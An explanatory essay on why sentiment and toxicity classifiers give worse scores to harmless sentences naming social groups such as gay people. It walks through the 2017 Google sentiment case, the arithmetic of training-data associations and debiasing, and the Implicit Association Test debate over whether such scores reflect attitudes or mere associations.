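# Group-linked bias in text classifiers: attitudes or statistical associations

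## What is a text classifier scoring when a sentence mentions a social group?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to text. Sentiment classifiers rate how positive or negative a text is, and companies use them on product reviews, social media posts and customer calls. Toxicity classifiers estimate how likely a comment is to count as rude, hateful or abusive, and news sites and social platforms use them to moderate discussions. Both often give worse scores to harmless sentences that name certain social groups. Such a systematic difference, in scores or in errors, is called group-linked bias. There is little doubt that it exists, but people dispute whether it is a value judgement about the group (and if so, whose) or a correlation the program picked up from its data.

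In a widely reported case from October 2017, Andrew Thompson tested short sentences on the sentiment analyser in Google's Cloud Natural Language, a service developers can build into their own products. The analyser scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Thompson's article for the technology site Motherboard, *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), reported that "I'm Christian" scored positive, "I'm a Sikh" more positive, and "I'm a Jew" slightly negative. Sentences about being homosexual or being a gay black woman also scored negative, and one about being a dog scored neutral.

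Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reported sentiment scores of 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". Other outlets ran the test themselves and got slightly different numbers. PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017) reported 0.1 for "I'm straight", −0.4 for "I'm homosexual" and −0.2 for the phrase "gay people". Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) listed −0.5 for "I'm a homosexual" and a neutral 0 for "White power". Soon after the first story ran, the score for "I'm black" rose from −0.1 to 0, and the score for "I'm a jew" fell from −0.1 to −0.2. The exact scores varied, but every outlet found that the statement about being straight scored higher than the one about being homosexual.

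Google apologised the same day. Its spokesperson told Motherboard that the company works to keep bias out of the service but does not always succeed, and added, "This is an example of one of those times, and we are sorry." Matsakis reported in *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* that the company promised to correct the specific case and to build "more inclusive algorithms". By then, two headlines had described the tool as "thinking" that being gay is bad or that gay people are bad, and another had said it had "opinions". Whether those words fit depends partly on what the score is supposed to measure.

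### From labelled examples to a flagged comment

Developers build most of these tools from examples that annotators have labelled as positive or negative, or as toxic or harmless. For sentiment, developers can also use film or restaurant reviews, which come with ratings. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If "good" keeps turning up in favourable reviews, the program learns to treat it as evidence of a favourable text, without anyone writing a rule for it. Motherboard explained that the effect can spread to other words, so if "translucent" often shares a sentence with "good", it acquires a positive weight of its own. The name of a social group can also acquire a weight this way.

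A trained classifier gives each new text a score that is easy to misread. Perspective API, for example, is a free toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It scores comments from 0 to 1, and the developers' page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, but only 3% when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman".

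That 32% is something like the model's confidence under an artificial assumption, because Jigsaw normalised the score against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real comment section resembles. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score does not correspond to how common toxic comments are, how severe a comment is, or how far annotators agree. So 32% does not mean that 32 readers in 100 would take offence, or that the comment is about a third as bad as a comment can be.

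Software turns a score into a decision by using a threshold, the value above which it treats a text as toxic or negative. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a default threshold of 0.8 in Talk, a commenting system that drew on Perspective. A commenter whose text scored above that got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a human moderator instead of appearing on the page. Researchers often used 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies never reported their threshold. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* advises customers to choose their own thresholds for sentiment. It gives the example of a user who first counts anything over 0.25 as clearly positive, then lowers the threshold to 0.15 after looking at the results. A text with a score of 0.2 would then count as clearly positive, although neither the text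 nor the classifier had changed.

A classifier can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. A famous example from Jigsaw's own early evaluations is "I am a gay man", which was scored as toxic. A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier misses, such as a hateful remark that contains no rude word and depends on background knowledge. Raising the threshold of a given classifier reduces false positives but produces more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

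The threshold also determines whether a group-linked difference in scores affects the writer. Neither of AlgorithmWatch's two sentences scores near 0.8, so Talk would have published both without comment. The difference could still matter for a harsher remark that already scored just below 0.8, if adding "As a Black woman" raised its score above the threshold.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

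The simplest tools look words up in a list instead of learning from labelled texts. One example is VADER, a sentiment tool designed for social media. Its makers had ten people rate more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to 4, then kept the roughly 7,500 whose average was not zero and on which the raters did not disagree too widely. VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* gives "okay" 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Hand-written rules adjust the total for word order and for intensifiers like "extremely". Anyone can open the file to see which word made a sentence score badly and how the ten people rated it.

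A blocklist involves no training and is cruder, since it rejects a whole text for a single listed word. The makers of C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, removed every page containing a word from a "bad words" list originally compiled to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a hand-checked sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual.

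Trained classifiers such as Perspective use a large set of learned numbers instead of the readable list. They can respond to combinations of words, but a bad score is much harder to trace.

The newest tools are language models that take a written policy along with the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier is not given the safety policy and has to infer it from examples that people labelled under it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy when running the model, which produces a verdict and a chain of reasoning. A developer who wants a different standard can edit the policy instead of retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Its own systems therefore run small classifiers first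 and pass on only the content that needs a closer look.

### Four things one number can blur

Suppose a newspaper prints this sentence: "Two men attacked a gay couple outside a bar on Saturday night." A reader who asks whether it is positive or negative could be asking about at least four different things.

When a reporter writes that a gay couple was beaten up, a sentiment tool's score could reflect four things. The first is the tone of the text, which is negative because the sentence describes violence. The second is the writer's stance towards the group. The reporter has expressed no hostility to gay people and probably sympathises with the couple. The third is how the group fares in the events described, which is badly. The fourth is the tool's own evaluation of gay people, if it has one. A strongly negative score would not be evidence of that evaluation, because any competent sentiment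 tool should give this sentence such a score.

*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) works out some of these distinctions for verbs such as "violate". If x violates y, the writer casts x as an antagonist and y as a victim, something bad has happened to y, y is presumably distressed, and y must have had some value. The event is bad for y, but the writer's view of y is favourable. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the resulting lexicon to a sentence much like the newspaper's, "A violently attacked B", and gives the writer's perspective as −0.6 on the attacker and 0.23 on the victim. Averaging scores for the words in the sentence would give a very negative result and miss the writer's sympathy for the victim.

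People also confuse sentiment towards a target with good or bad news unless they are told to separate the two. Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013), in *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, asked annotators to label the sentiment in newspaper quotations and got agreement below 50%. Telling them to rate only the sentiment towards the target, and to ignore whether the news was good or bad, raised agreement to 60%. After further instructions, including not to draw on background knowledge, it reached 81%. The team had also noticed that automatic systems gave negative values to people who only appeared in bad news, such as coverage of the 2008 financial crisis, even when they were trying to help.

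Google Cloud's documentation unintentionally shows how a sentiment score can count a fan's grief against the person being mourned. The service has a separate function for scoring sentiment towards a particular person or thing, and the sample text comes from a fan of the singer Marvin Gaye. Gaye scores 0.4 in "Marvin Gaye is the best" and −0.2 in "It was so sad when Marvin Gaye died".

How often tone and stance differ depends on the material. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) found that a tweet's sentiment helps to show whether its writer is for or against a given target, but is not enough on its own. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced a separate measure, "regard", for how a text makes a group look. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment and positive in regard. The rank correlation between VADER's sentiment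 scores and human ratings of regard, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 for sentences about how people are respected or described, and 0.54 for sentences about their jobs. Sentiment is therefore a fairly loose proxy for hostility to a group.

"I'm gay" is a stranger case than the newspaper report because so little in it could justify a negative score. The tone is flat, the writer belongs to the group and expresses no dislike of it, and nothing bad happens to anyone. Google Cloud's current documentation describes sentiment analysis as a way to determine "a writer's attitude". By that standard, −0.2 is a wrong estimate of how the writer feels, though the headlines presented it as an accurate measure of the tool's own attitude.

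Word choice may explain part of the further drop from "gay" (−0.2) to "homosexual" (−0.4). Many gay and lesbian people find "homosexual" outdated and derogatory, partly because of its clinical history. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2015 it became much more strongly associated with dehumanising language than "gay" did. The word can therefore be some evidence of a writer's stance, though weaker evidence when the writer is describing himself. This difference between the two words doesn't explain why "I'm gay" scored below "I'm straight".

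### Attitude or association

There are two ways to read a classifier's score for a sentence that mentions a social group. On the attitude reading, the score reflects an unfavourable attitude toward the group, meaning a lasting evaluation that guides how its holder responds. On the association reading, the score reflects no view of anyone, only a link the classifier learned between a word and a label because the two occurred together often enough in the data.

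The 2017 coverage described the bias both as an attitude and as a product of training data, often within a single article. PinkNews wrote that the analyser "doesn't like gay people" and, a few paragraphs later, attributed the result to biases in the training data. Motherboard's headline referred to what the analyser "thinks", while its article summarised the mechanism as "biased data in, biased classifications out".

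The attitude reading is also incomplete until we specify who holds the attitude. It could be the system itself, as the headlines suggest if taken literally. It could also be the annotators, whose reactions to the example texts became the labels, or the designers, who define "toxic", choose the examples and recommend a threshold. With a policy-reading model, whoever writes the policy takes over part of the designers' role, as Hartmann and colleagues observe of similar tools.

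A classifier's bias can be both a statistical association and evidence of an attitude, if the attitude can belong to a person. If annotators dislike gay people and mark harmless sentences about them as negative, a classifier trained on those labels contains a statistical association that reflects the annotators' attitude. Annotators with no such dislike could produce much the same association by correctly labelling insults as negative in a set of comments where "gay" appears mostly as an insult. "I'm homosexual" could score −0.4 in both cases. Distinguishing the two would require some knowledge of the training texts and the people who labelled them, and Google declined to explain to Motherboard how it had trained the analyser.

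## How does training link a group's name to a bad score?

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early toxicity classifier that researchers at Jigsaw trained on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The team traced this mistake to how often "gay" appeared in the comments, which was in 3% of the toxic ones but only 0.5% overall.

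We can also use those percentages to estimate what share of the comments containing a word were toxic. In the team's test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, toxic comments containing "gay" made up 3% of 9.6%, or 0.29%, of all comments. Comments containing "gay" made up 0.5% of all comments, so about 58% of them were toxic. The last column below repeats this calculation for other terms.

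| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Rough share of comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The link to toxicity was strong for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" and nearly absent for "black" and "white". "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere, but it appeared in only 0.01% of them, which is about one comment. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the counts mostly reflect which words Wikipedia's editors use to insult each other.

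### The arithmetic of one word

An invented example, with round numbers close to those for "gay", shows how such counts become a score. Suppose a collection has 10,000 toxic comments and 90,000 harmless ones, and a term appears in 300 of the toxic comments and 200 of the harmless ones.

The chance that a comment containing the term is toxic is 300 / (300 + 200) = 0.6. The base rate, which is the chance that a randomly picked comment is toxic, is 10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1.

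To measure how much evidence the term provides, compare how common it is in each kind of comment:

- In toxic comments: 300 / 10,000 = 3%
- In harmless comments: 200 / 90,000 = 0.222%
- Likelihood ratio: 3 / 0.222 = 13.5
- Log-likelihood ratio: ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6

A log-likelihood ratio of zero means that the term is equally common in both kinds of comment, so it is not evidence for either. A negative value counts as evidence that a comment is harmless.

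Logarithms let a simple classifier add up the evidence word by word. It starts from the base rate, odds of 1 to 9, which is −2.2 as a logarithm. The term adds 2.6, bringing the total to 0.4, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.6. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, they add nothing, and the sentence scores 0.6 because of one word.

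The term can also push a mildly rude comment up to a threshold such as Talk's 0.8. Suppose a mild insult adds 1.0 on the same scale. In a comment with the term, the insult raises the total to 1.4, a probability of about 0.8. In a comment whose other words are all uninformative, the same insult gives a probability of only 0.23.

The classifier built by Dixon and colleagues was a convolutional neural network, which responds to short runs of words as well as to single ones, so it could in principle have separated "I am a gay man" from an insult. But little in its training pushed it to make that distinction. In the example, a classifier makes 200 mistakes if it flags every comment containing the term and 300 if it lets them all through, so flagging them all works better until it can tell them apart. Those 200 mistakes are also only 0.2% of the collection, so they barely affect a test of overall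 accuracy. Dixon and colleagues write that the model had "no error signal" that would require finer distinctions.

Length probably made things worse. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia data tended to be short, and "I am a gay man" has five words.

### Adding harmless examples

The same arithmetic suggests a repair. Keep every toxic comment and every label, and add harmless comments that contain the term until it is equally common in both kinds. If n is the number of comments to add, then:

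- (200 + n) / (90,000 + n) = 0.03
- 200 + n = 2,700 + 0.03n
- 0.97n = 2,500
- n ≈ 2,577

The term now occurs in 3% of harmless comments (2,777 of 92,577), the same share as in toxic ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Of the 3,077 comments with the term, 300 (9.7%) are toxic, which matches the new base rate. The simple classifier would give "I am a gay man" the same score as any other sentence made of uninformative words.

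Dixon and colleagues tried this on the real classifier. They added 4,620 pieces of text from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms with the most lopsided counts, and matched them to the comments by length. They assumed that article text was harmless, and when they had 1,000 samples labelled to check, 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of article text to see whether any extra data would have helped. They trained each version ten times.

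The targeted additions reduced the spread in false positive rates between identity terms by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94 on the team's summary measure. The random additions increased it slightly, to 77.72. The spread in false negative rates also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, although the team had added no toxic examples.

This barely reduced overall performance, which the researchers measured as the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That chance fell from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary Wikipedia comments and rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on invented sentences containing identity terms.

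The experiment is strong evidence for the association reading because the team changed the counts but kept the original labels, including any stereotypes they reflected, and the bias still shrank. But more than two thirds of the spread in false positives remained, so the counts the team corrected were only part of the cause.

### Associations from unlabelled text

A word can get a bad score even if nobody labelled a text containing it. Many classifiers start from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Another program has already computed these numbers from a huge amount of unlabelled text, giving similar numbers to words that tend to appear in similar surroundings. A classifier that learns to treat "awful" as negative will therefore also tend to give low scores to words with similar numbers.

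Robyn Speer's 2017 ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, shows how easily this goes wrong. Speer trained a simple classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using a published list of such words and GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings computed from web pages. The classifier got 95% of the listed words held back for testing right. It scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, so "This example is pretty cool" got 3.89 and "meh, this example sucks" got −1.18.

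Then Speer tried sentences with no opinion in them. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, while the same sentence scored 1.41 with "Chinese" and 0.39 with "Mexican". "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, compared with 1.40 for Heather, 0.98 for Yvette and −0.47 for Shaniqua. Since the rest of each sentence stayed the same, the differences came from the embedding of one word. Speer had seen the problem before in real restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants scored lower for no good reason. Adding 800 neutral words to the training list made little difference.

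The bias in this case was in the embeddings before the classifier existed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had measured it earlier in 2017, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, by adapting the Implicit Association Test from psychology. People taking that test respond faster when they pair concepts they already associate, such as flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

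Their test works in two steps. For each word, they took its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words:

s(word) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

They then compared two groups of words, such as flowers and insects:

effect size = (average s for flowers − average s for insects) / standard deviation of s over both groups

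Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and musical instruments as more pleasant than weapons, with 1.53. European American names scored as more pleasant than African American names, with 1.41. By the usual convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The original test on people gave 1.35, 1.66 and 1.17 for the same comparisons, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly because the "subjects" in their version are words.

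The same calculation on the same GloVe embeddings produced both the flower result and the name result. Few people would conclude from the flower result that GloVe likes flowers, so anyone who takes the name result as evidence that GloVe itself dislikes a group needs to explain what makes that result different.

### From embeddings to language models

Newer classifiers usually start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Several recent studies have checked whether correlations in the pretraining data reappear in the model.

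Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic tools to label nearly 200 million pictures of people in a collection of captioned web images. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured how often captions containing the word came with pictures of women rather than men. They compared this with how strongly CLIP, a model trained on the collection to match pictures with text, linked the word to women. A straight-line fit using only the caption counts accounted for 60–70% of the model's gender bias.

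They also found that captions with crime-related words accompanied pictures of Middle Eastern people about three times as often as expected from those people's share of the collection. But their results on whether the models picked up racial associations from the data were inconclusive, because the words appeared too rarely with pictures of people who were not white. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate and Slaughter, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and likewise found that the choice of data helps predict a model's bias. Both studies concern models that combine images and text, so they are only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

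The most detailed evidence for text alone comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues' *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026). They examined more than 780 versions of language models saved at different points in training. They gave the models pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people, and recorded which sentence the model treated as more likely. For two of the models, they also counted how often the key words occurred near each other in samples of each model's training text.

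At the start of training, the models' preferences had no relation to these counts. After 2,000 steps the two were clearly correlated, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. In one model, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining, when the model was rapidly getting better at language. Most of this preference remained after the model was later trained to follow instructions. The correlation can't prove that the counts caused the preferences, but the timing is what one would expect if they did.

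It is less clear how much this affects toxicity scores. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) further trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the same Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. The labelled comments mattered more than the pretraining. A 10% increase in the share of an identity term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, while a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with a rise of only 3.7%. Adding random noise to the model's embeddings reduced the typical bias a little but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

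However, the study also found that changing the counts by removing some of the comments that mentioned identity terms had little effect on the pretrained model's bias. This differed from the earlier experiment, in which Dixon and colleagues had reduced bias by adding harmless text. Steed and colleagues suggest that the counts are only a stand-in for the contexts in which people use a word, and that removing comments doesn't change the contexts in those that remain. If so, the worked example describes older classifiers better than those that start from a pretrained model.

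### Right about the data, wrong about the sentence

A classifier can reflect its training data accurately and still give biased scores. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, describes such a case. When users complained about Perspective's scores for harmless comments with identity terms, Jigsaw audited the training data. Most of the comments that contained terms for race, religion and gender had toxic labels, and the labels were correct. (The Wikipedia counts are less extreme. By the rough calculation above, "gay" is the only listed term for which most comments were toxic.) The classifier had learned a real correlation, but it still scored harmless comments wrongly.

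In the worked example, 0.6 is the probability that a comment picked at random from those in the collection containing the term is toxic. A moderation tool has to judge whether a particular comment is toxic, and the full sentence "I am a gay man" is much better evidence of that than how often comments containing the term are toxic. A classifier that gives this sentence a score of 0.6 is wrong about the comment, even though the score correctly describes the data.

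This can happen even when an association is also true of the world outside the data. Caliskan and colleagues found that the link between an occupation's name and female words in GloVe tracked the percentage of women in that job in the United States, with a correlation of 0.90 across 50 occupations. Surgeons, for example, are more often men. But when Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise people's occupations from online biographies, it correctly identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography was about a man. They had removed the pronouns, so the model must have relied on other clues to gender. If a woman's biography describes her work as a surgeon, the model should identify her as one, regardless of the proportion of women in the profession.

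Text can also underrepresent women in occupations while ranking those occupations roughly correctly by their share of women. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined 220 occupations in Dolma, a huge public collection of training text, and found that only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were less visible in the text than in the workforce, and the language model trained on it slightly exaggerated the gap. The text can still correlate highly with employment figures, because a high correlation only requires that jobs with more women have stronger links to female words.

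It is hard to say what an association between a personal name and a bad score could be accurate about. GloVe may correctly reflect how people on the web write about women called Shaniqua, but that doesn't make "My name is Shaniqua" a negative sentence. Speer writes that there was "never anything 'accurate' about the overt racism" in the standard embeddings.

Speer also tested whether reducing the bias would make the classifier worse. The tutorial measures bias by comparing how much scores differ between ethnic groups of names with how much they differ within each group. This measure was 13.0 with GloVe and 3.8 with Numberbatch, Speer's own embeddings, which include a step to reduce ethnic and gender bias. Accuracy on the held-back list of positive and negative words rose from 95.0% to 97.5%. Numberbatch differs from GloVe in other ways too, so the bias reduction may not be the cause of the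 higher accuracy, but the classifier clearly did not need the bias to be accurate.

### Someone chose the data

Critics of the association reading can object that it makes the training data sound as if nobody chose it. People decided to train a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia arguments and to use a crawl of the web as a source of word meanings, and other choices would have produced different associations.

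Bias varies with the text used for pretraining. When Speer replaced GloVe with embeddings based on Google News, the measure of ethnic bias rose from 13.0 to 15.6. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared versions of the language model BERT and found that, before any toxicity training, those pretrained on Wikipedia were consistently less biased than those pretrained on unmoderated web text.

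Developers can also edit a text collection before training on it. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences from web pages by whether they made a group look good or bad, then removed enough unfavourable ones to bring their share down to at most 1% for every group. The chance of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its earlier value, while links to words like "hospitality" survived or grew slightly. The researchers did not train a model on the edited text, so the effect on scores is unknown.

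The objection is therefore right that developers share responsibility for what a classifier learns. But the associations don't necessarily express the developers' attitudes, because the effects of these choices are hard to foresee. Yahia and colleagues compared models built from 25 different mixtures of pretraining data. Leaving out text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. In another comparison, a mixture of two sources produced more stereotyped preferences than either source did alone. A developer could have chosen that mixture without wanting the result or knowing about it.

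The associations also don't simply express the attitudes of the people who wrote the text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the word-embedding study, points out that web text does not represent any one population. A few prolific writers can contribute more to a word's embedding than thousands of people who rarely post.

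Deciding which associations to remove requires a value judgement. A toxicity classifier is supposed to learn that "idiot" goes with toxic comments, and it learns to link "gay" with them in the same way. The word counts cannot show that one link is useful and the other is a mistake. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that prejudice is a form of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences", so they think no algorithm can remove it without help from people who know the society in question. Dixon and colleagues had to decide that "gay" should not count against a comment before they could correct for it. They added article text to their training data, which made the data less like real talk-page comments but made the classifier fairer to people who write harmless comments about being gay.

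## What would it take for a score to express an attitude?

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the reaction-time test that Caliskan and colleagues later adapted for word embeddings. In the version about race, most people, including some who sincerely report no preference, respond faster when White Americans share a response key with pleasant words. Some researchers take this as evidence of an attitude that people can't or won't report. Others think it shows only which associations people have come across.

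### An association measured in milliseconds

In the version about flowers and insects, a person sits at a computer and sorts words by pressing one of two keys. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, describe five stages:

1. Press left for insects ("cockroach") and right for flowers ("rose").
2. Press left for unpleasant words ("rotten") and right for pleasant ones ("happy").
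3. Do both tasks at once, with insects and unpleasant words on the left and flowers and pleasant words on the right.
4. Sort insects and flowers again with the keys reversed.
5. Do both tasks with the new keys, so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects share one with pleasant words.

Most people are slower in stage 5. The original score was the difference in average response time between stages 3 and 5. A later version, the D score, also takes account of how much a person's times vary:

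D = (average time in stage 5 − average time in stage 3) / standard deviation of the times in both stages

Someone who averages 750 milliseconds in stage 3 and 900 in stage 5, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a D score of 0.5. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores just because they are slow at everything.

Researchers can replace the flowers and insects with any two groups. In *The associations in our heads belong to us* (2008), Nosek and Hansen gave the race version of the test to 142 students and found an average D score of 0.47 in favour of White Americans, on a scale from −2 to 2.

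### Do the associations belong to the person?

Karpinski and Hilton suggest that a high score on the race test may show only that a person has encountered more pairings of White people with good things and Black people with bad things than the reverse, and may not reflect the person's own evaluation. The association reading explains a classifier's score in the same way.

Karpinski and Hilton first tested the idea on flowers and insects, because people have little reason to hide their opinions of them. In two groups of 43 and 28 students, IAT scores did not correlate with how much the students said they liked flowers and insects. In a later experiment, people's stated attitudes predicted their behaviour, but their IAT scores did not. In another, exposure to new associations changed people's IAT scores but not their stated attitudes. However, the flower and insect groups were so small that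 a correlation would have to reach about 0.3 or 0.4 to be statistically significant, so Karpinski and Hilton could easily have missed a moderate one.

Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock went further in a 2004 article whose title asked whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the IAT. Tetlock and Arkes (2004), in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*, a reply to their critics, restate three objections to treating a high score as a sign of prejudice:

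- People can know that a stereotype is widespread, and respond faster because of it, without endorsing it.
- The negative feeling behind a score may be shame, guilt or embarrassment, not hostility.
- Part of the association may come from real differences between groups, and people might revise it if the evidence changed.

Their example of the last point is Jackson, who had admitted fearing that a pedestrian behind him was Black, although the overwhelming majority of Black pedestrians meant him no harm. Tetlock and Arkes think that someone who responds to crime rates in this way is not necessarily a bigot. They add that, as citizens, they support laws and customs against using racial statistics to judge individuals, because otherwise many innocent people would lose jobs and loans.

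In *No Place for Nostalgia in Science* (2004), Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald argue that endorsement is the wrong test for an attitude. They define implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that people cannot accurately identify by introspection, but that still produce favourable or unfavourable feelings. To them, asking whether someone endorses such a trace makes no more sense than asking whether a dog endorses a bone. They also reject the phrase "mere association", because associations can predict behaviour. They cite a review of 86 samples in which Implicit Association Test scores predicted, among other things, unfriendliness towards Black people and gay men, and predicted discrimination better than people's own reports did. They do not think prejudice requires hostility either, because people often think warmly of women and still discriminate against a woman who steps outside an expected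 role.

Nosek and Hansen tested the objection about shared knowledge in seven studies covering 158 samples, with a total sample size of 107,709 (some volunteers took part more than once). Participants took an IAT, reported their own feelings about the same subject, and estimated how the average person or their culture felt about it. The largest study covered 95 topics, from Coke and Pepsi to Black and White Americans. The median correlation between IAT scores and people's own reported attitudes was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for their estimates of other people's attitudes. The weaker correlation mostly disappeared after the researchers controlled for people's own attitudes.

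This is strong evidence that people's scores don't simply reflect what they believe others think. It is much weaker evidence against Karpinski and Hilton, who made a claim about exposure. Years of films and news reports could leave associations in someone who would describe the views common in their culture inaccurately. Nosek and Hansen accept that experience, including cultural experience, forms these associations, but they don't think the source matters. In their view, an association belongs to a person if it is in that person's memory and can affect what the person thinks and does.

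Nosek and Hansen discuss an experiment by Han, Olson and Fazio but interpret it differently. Participants learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another was bad, and some then watched a video of children who preferred the bad one. Those who watched it said the children's answers were silly, but their IAT scores still reflected what the children had said. Han and colleagues concluded that the test picks up information that is not part of a person's attitude. Nosek and Hansen concluded that information can form an association, and later affect behaviour, even if the person rejects it. They allow, however, that an association that never influences anything might not count as an attitude.

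### What the critics conceded

Tetlock and Arkes agree with more of this than their critics assumed. They call implicit attitudes "plausible psychological constructs" and say they never thought that people must consciously endorse their attitudes. But they do not accept that a negative attitude towards a group is automatically a prejudice. Calling people prejudiced condemns them, and they argue that no measurement of response times can establish what deserves condemnation.

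They also say that they would change their minds if IAT scores were strongly linked to the three elements of the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 definition of prejudice (antipathy, rigidity and mistaken belief). They would also count it against an important part of their position if the scores predicted unequal treatment of equally qualified Black and White applicants.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the evidence meets that standard. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, Blanton, Jaccard, Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed two influential studies cited as evidence that the IAT predicts discrimination, and judged the support weak. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) write that few psychological concepts are "so popular yet so misunderstood" as implicit prejudice. In *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT*, Jost (2018) replies that the objections are not new or fatal, and that researchers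 have not ignored them.

Tetlock and Arkes agree with their critics that people can have attitudes they don't endorse, which is the most useful result of this exchange for classifiers. If that is true, we can't tell whether a classifier's scores express an attitude just from the fact that it endorses nothing. If Nosek and Hansen are right, we also can't tell just from the fact that its associations came from other people's text.

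### A bias with no stored stereotype

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, compares people and machines more directly. Her example is a program that predicts from people's ages whether they are good with computers. For each new person, it finds the five stored examples closest in age and assigns the label that most of them have. If most of the older people in the examples are labelled "bad with computers", a new older person will get that label too. The program contains ages, labels and a way of measuring distance, but no rule saying that elderly people are bad with computers. Johnson calls a bias of this kind "truly implicit".

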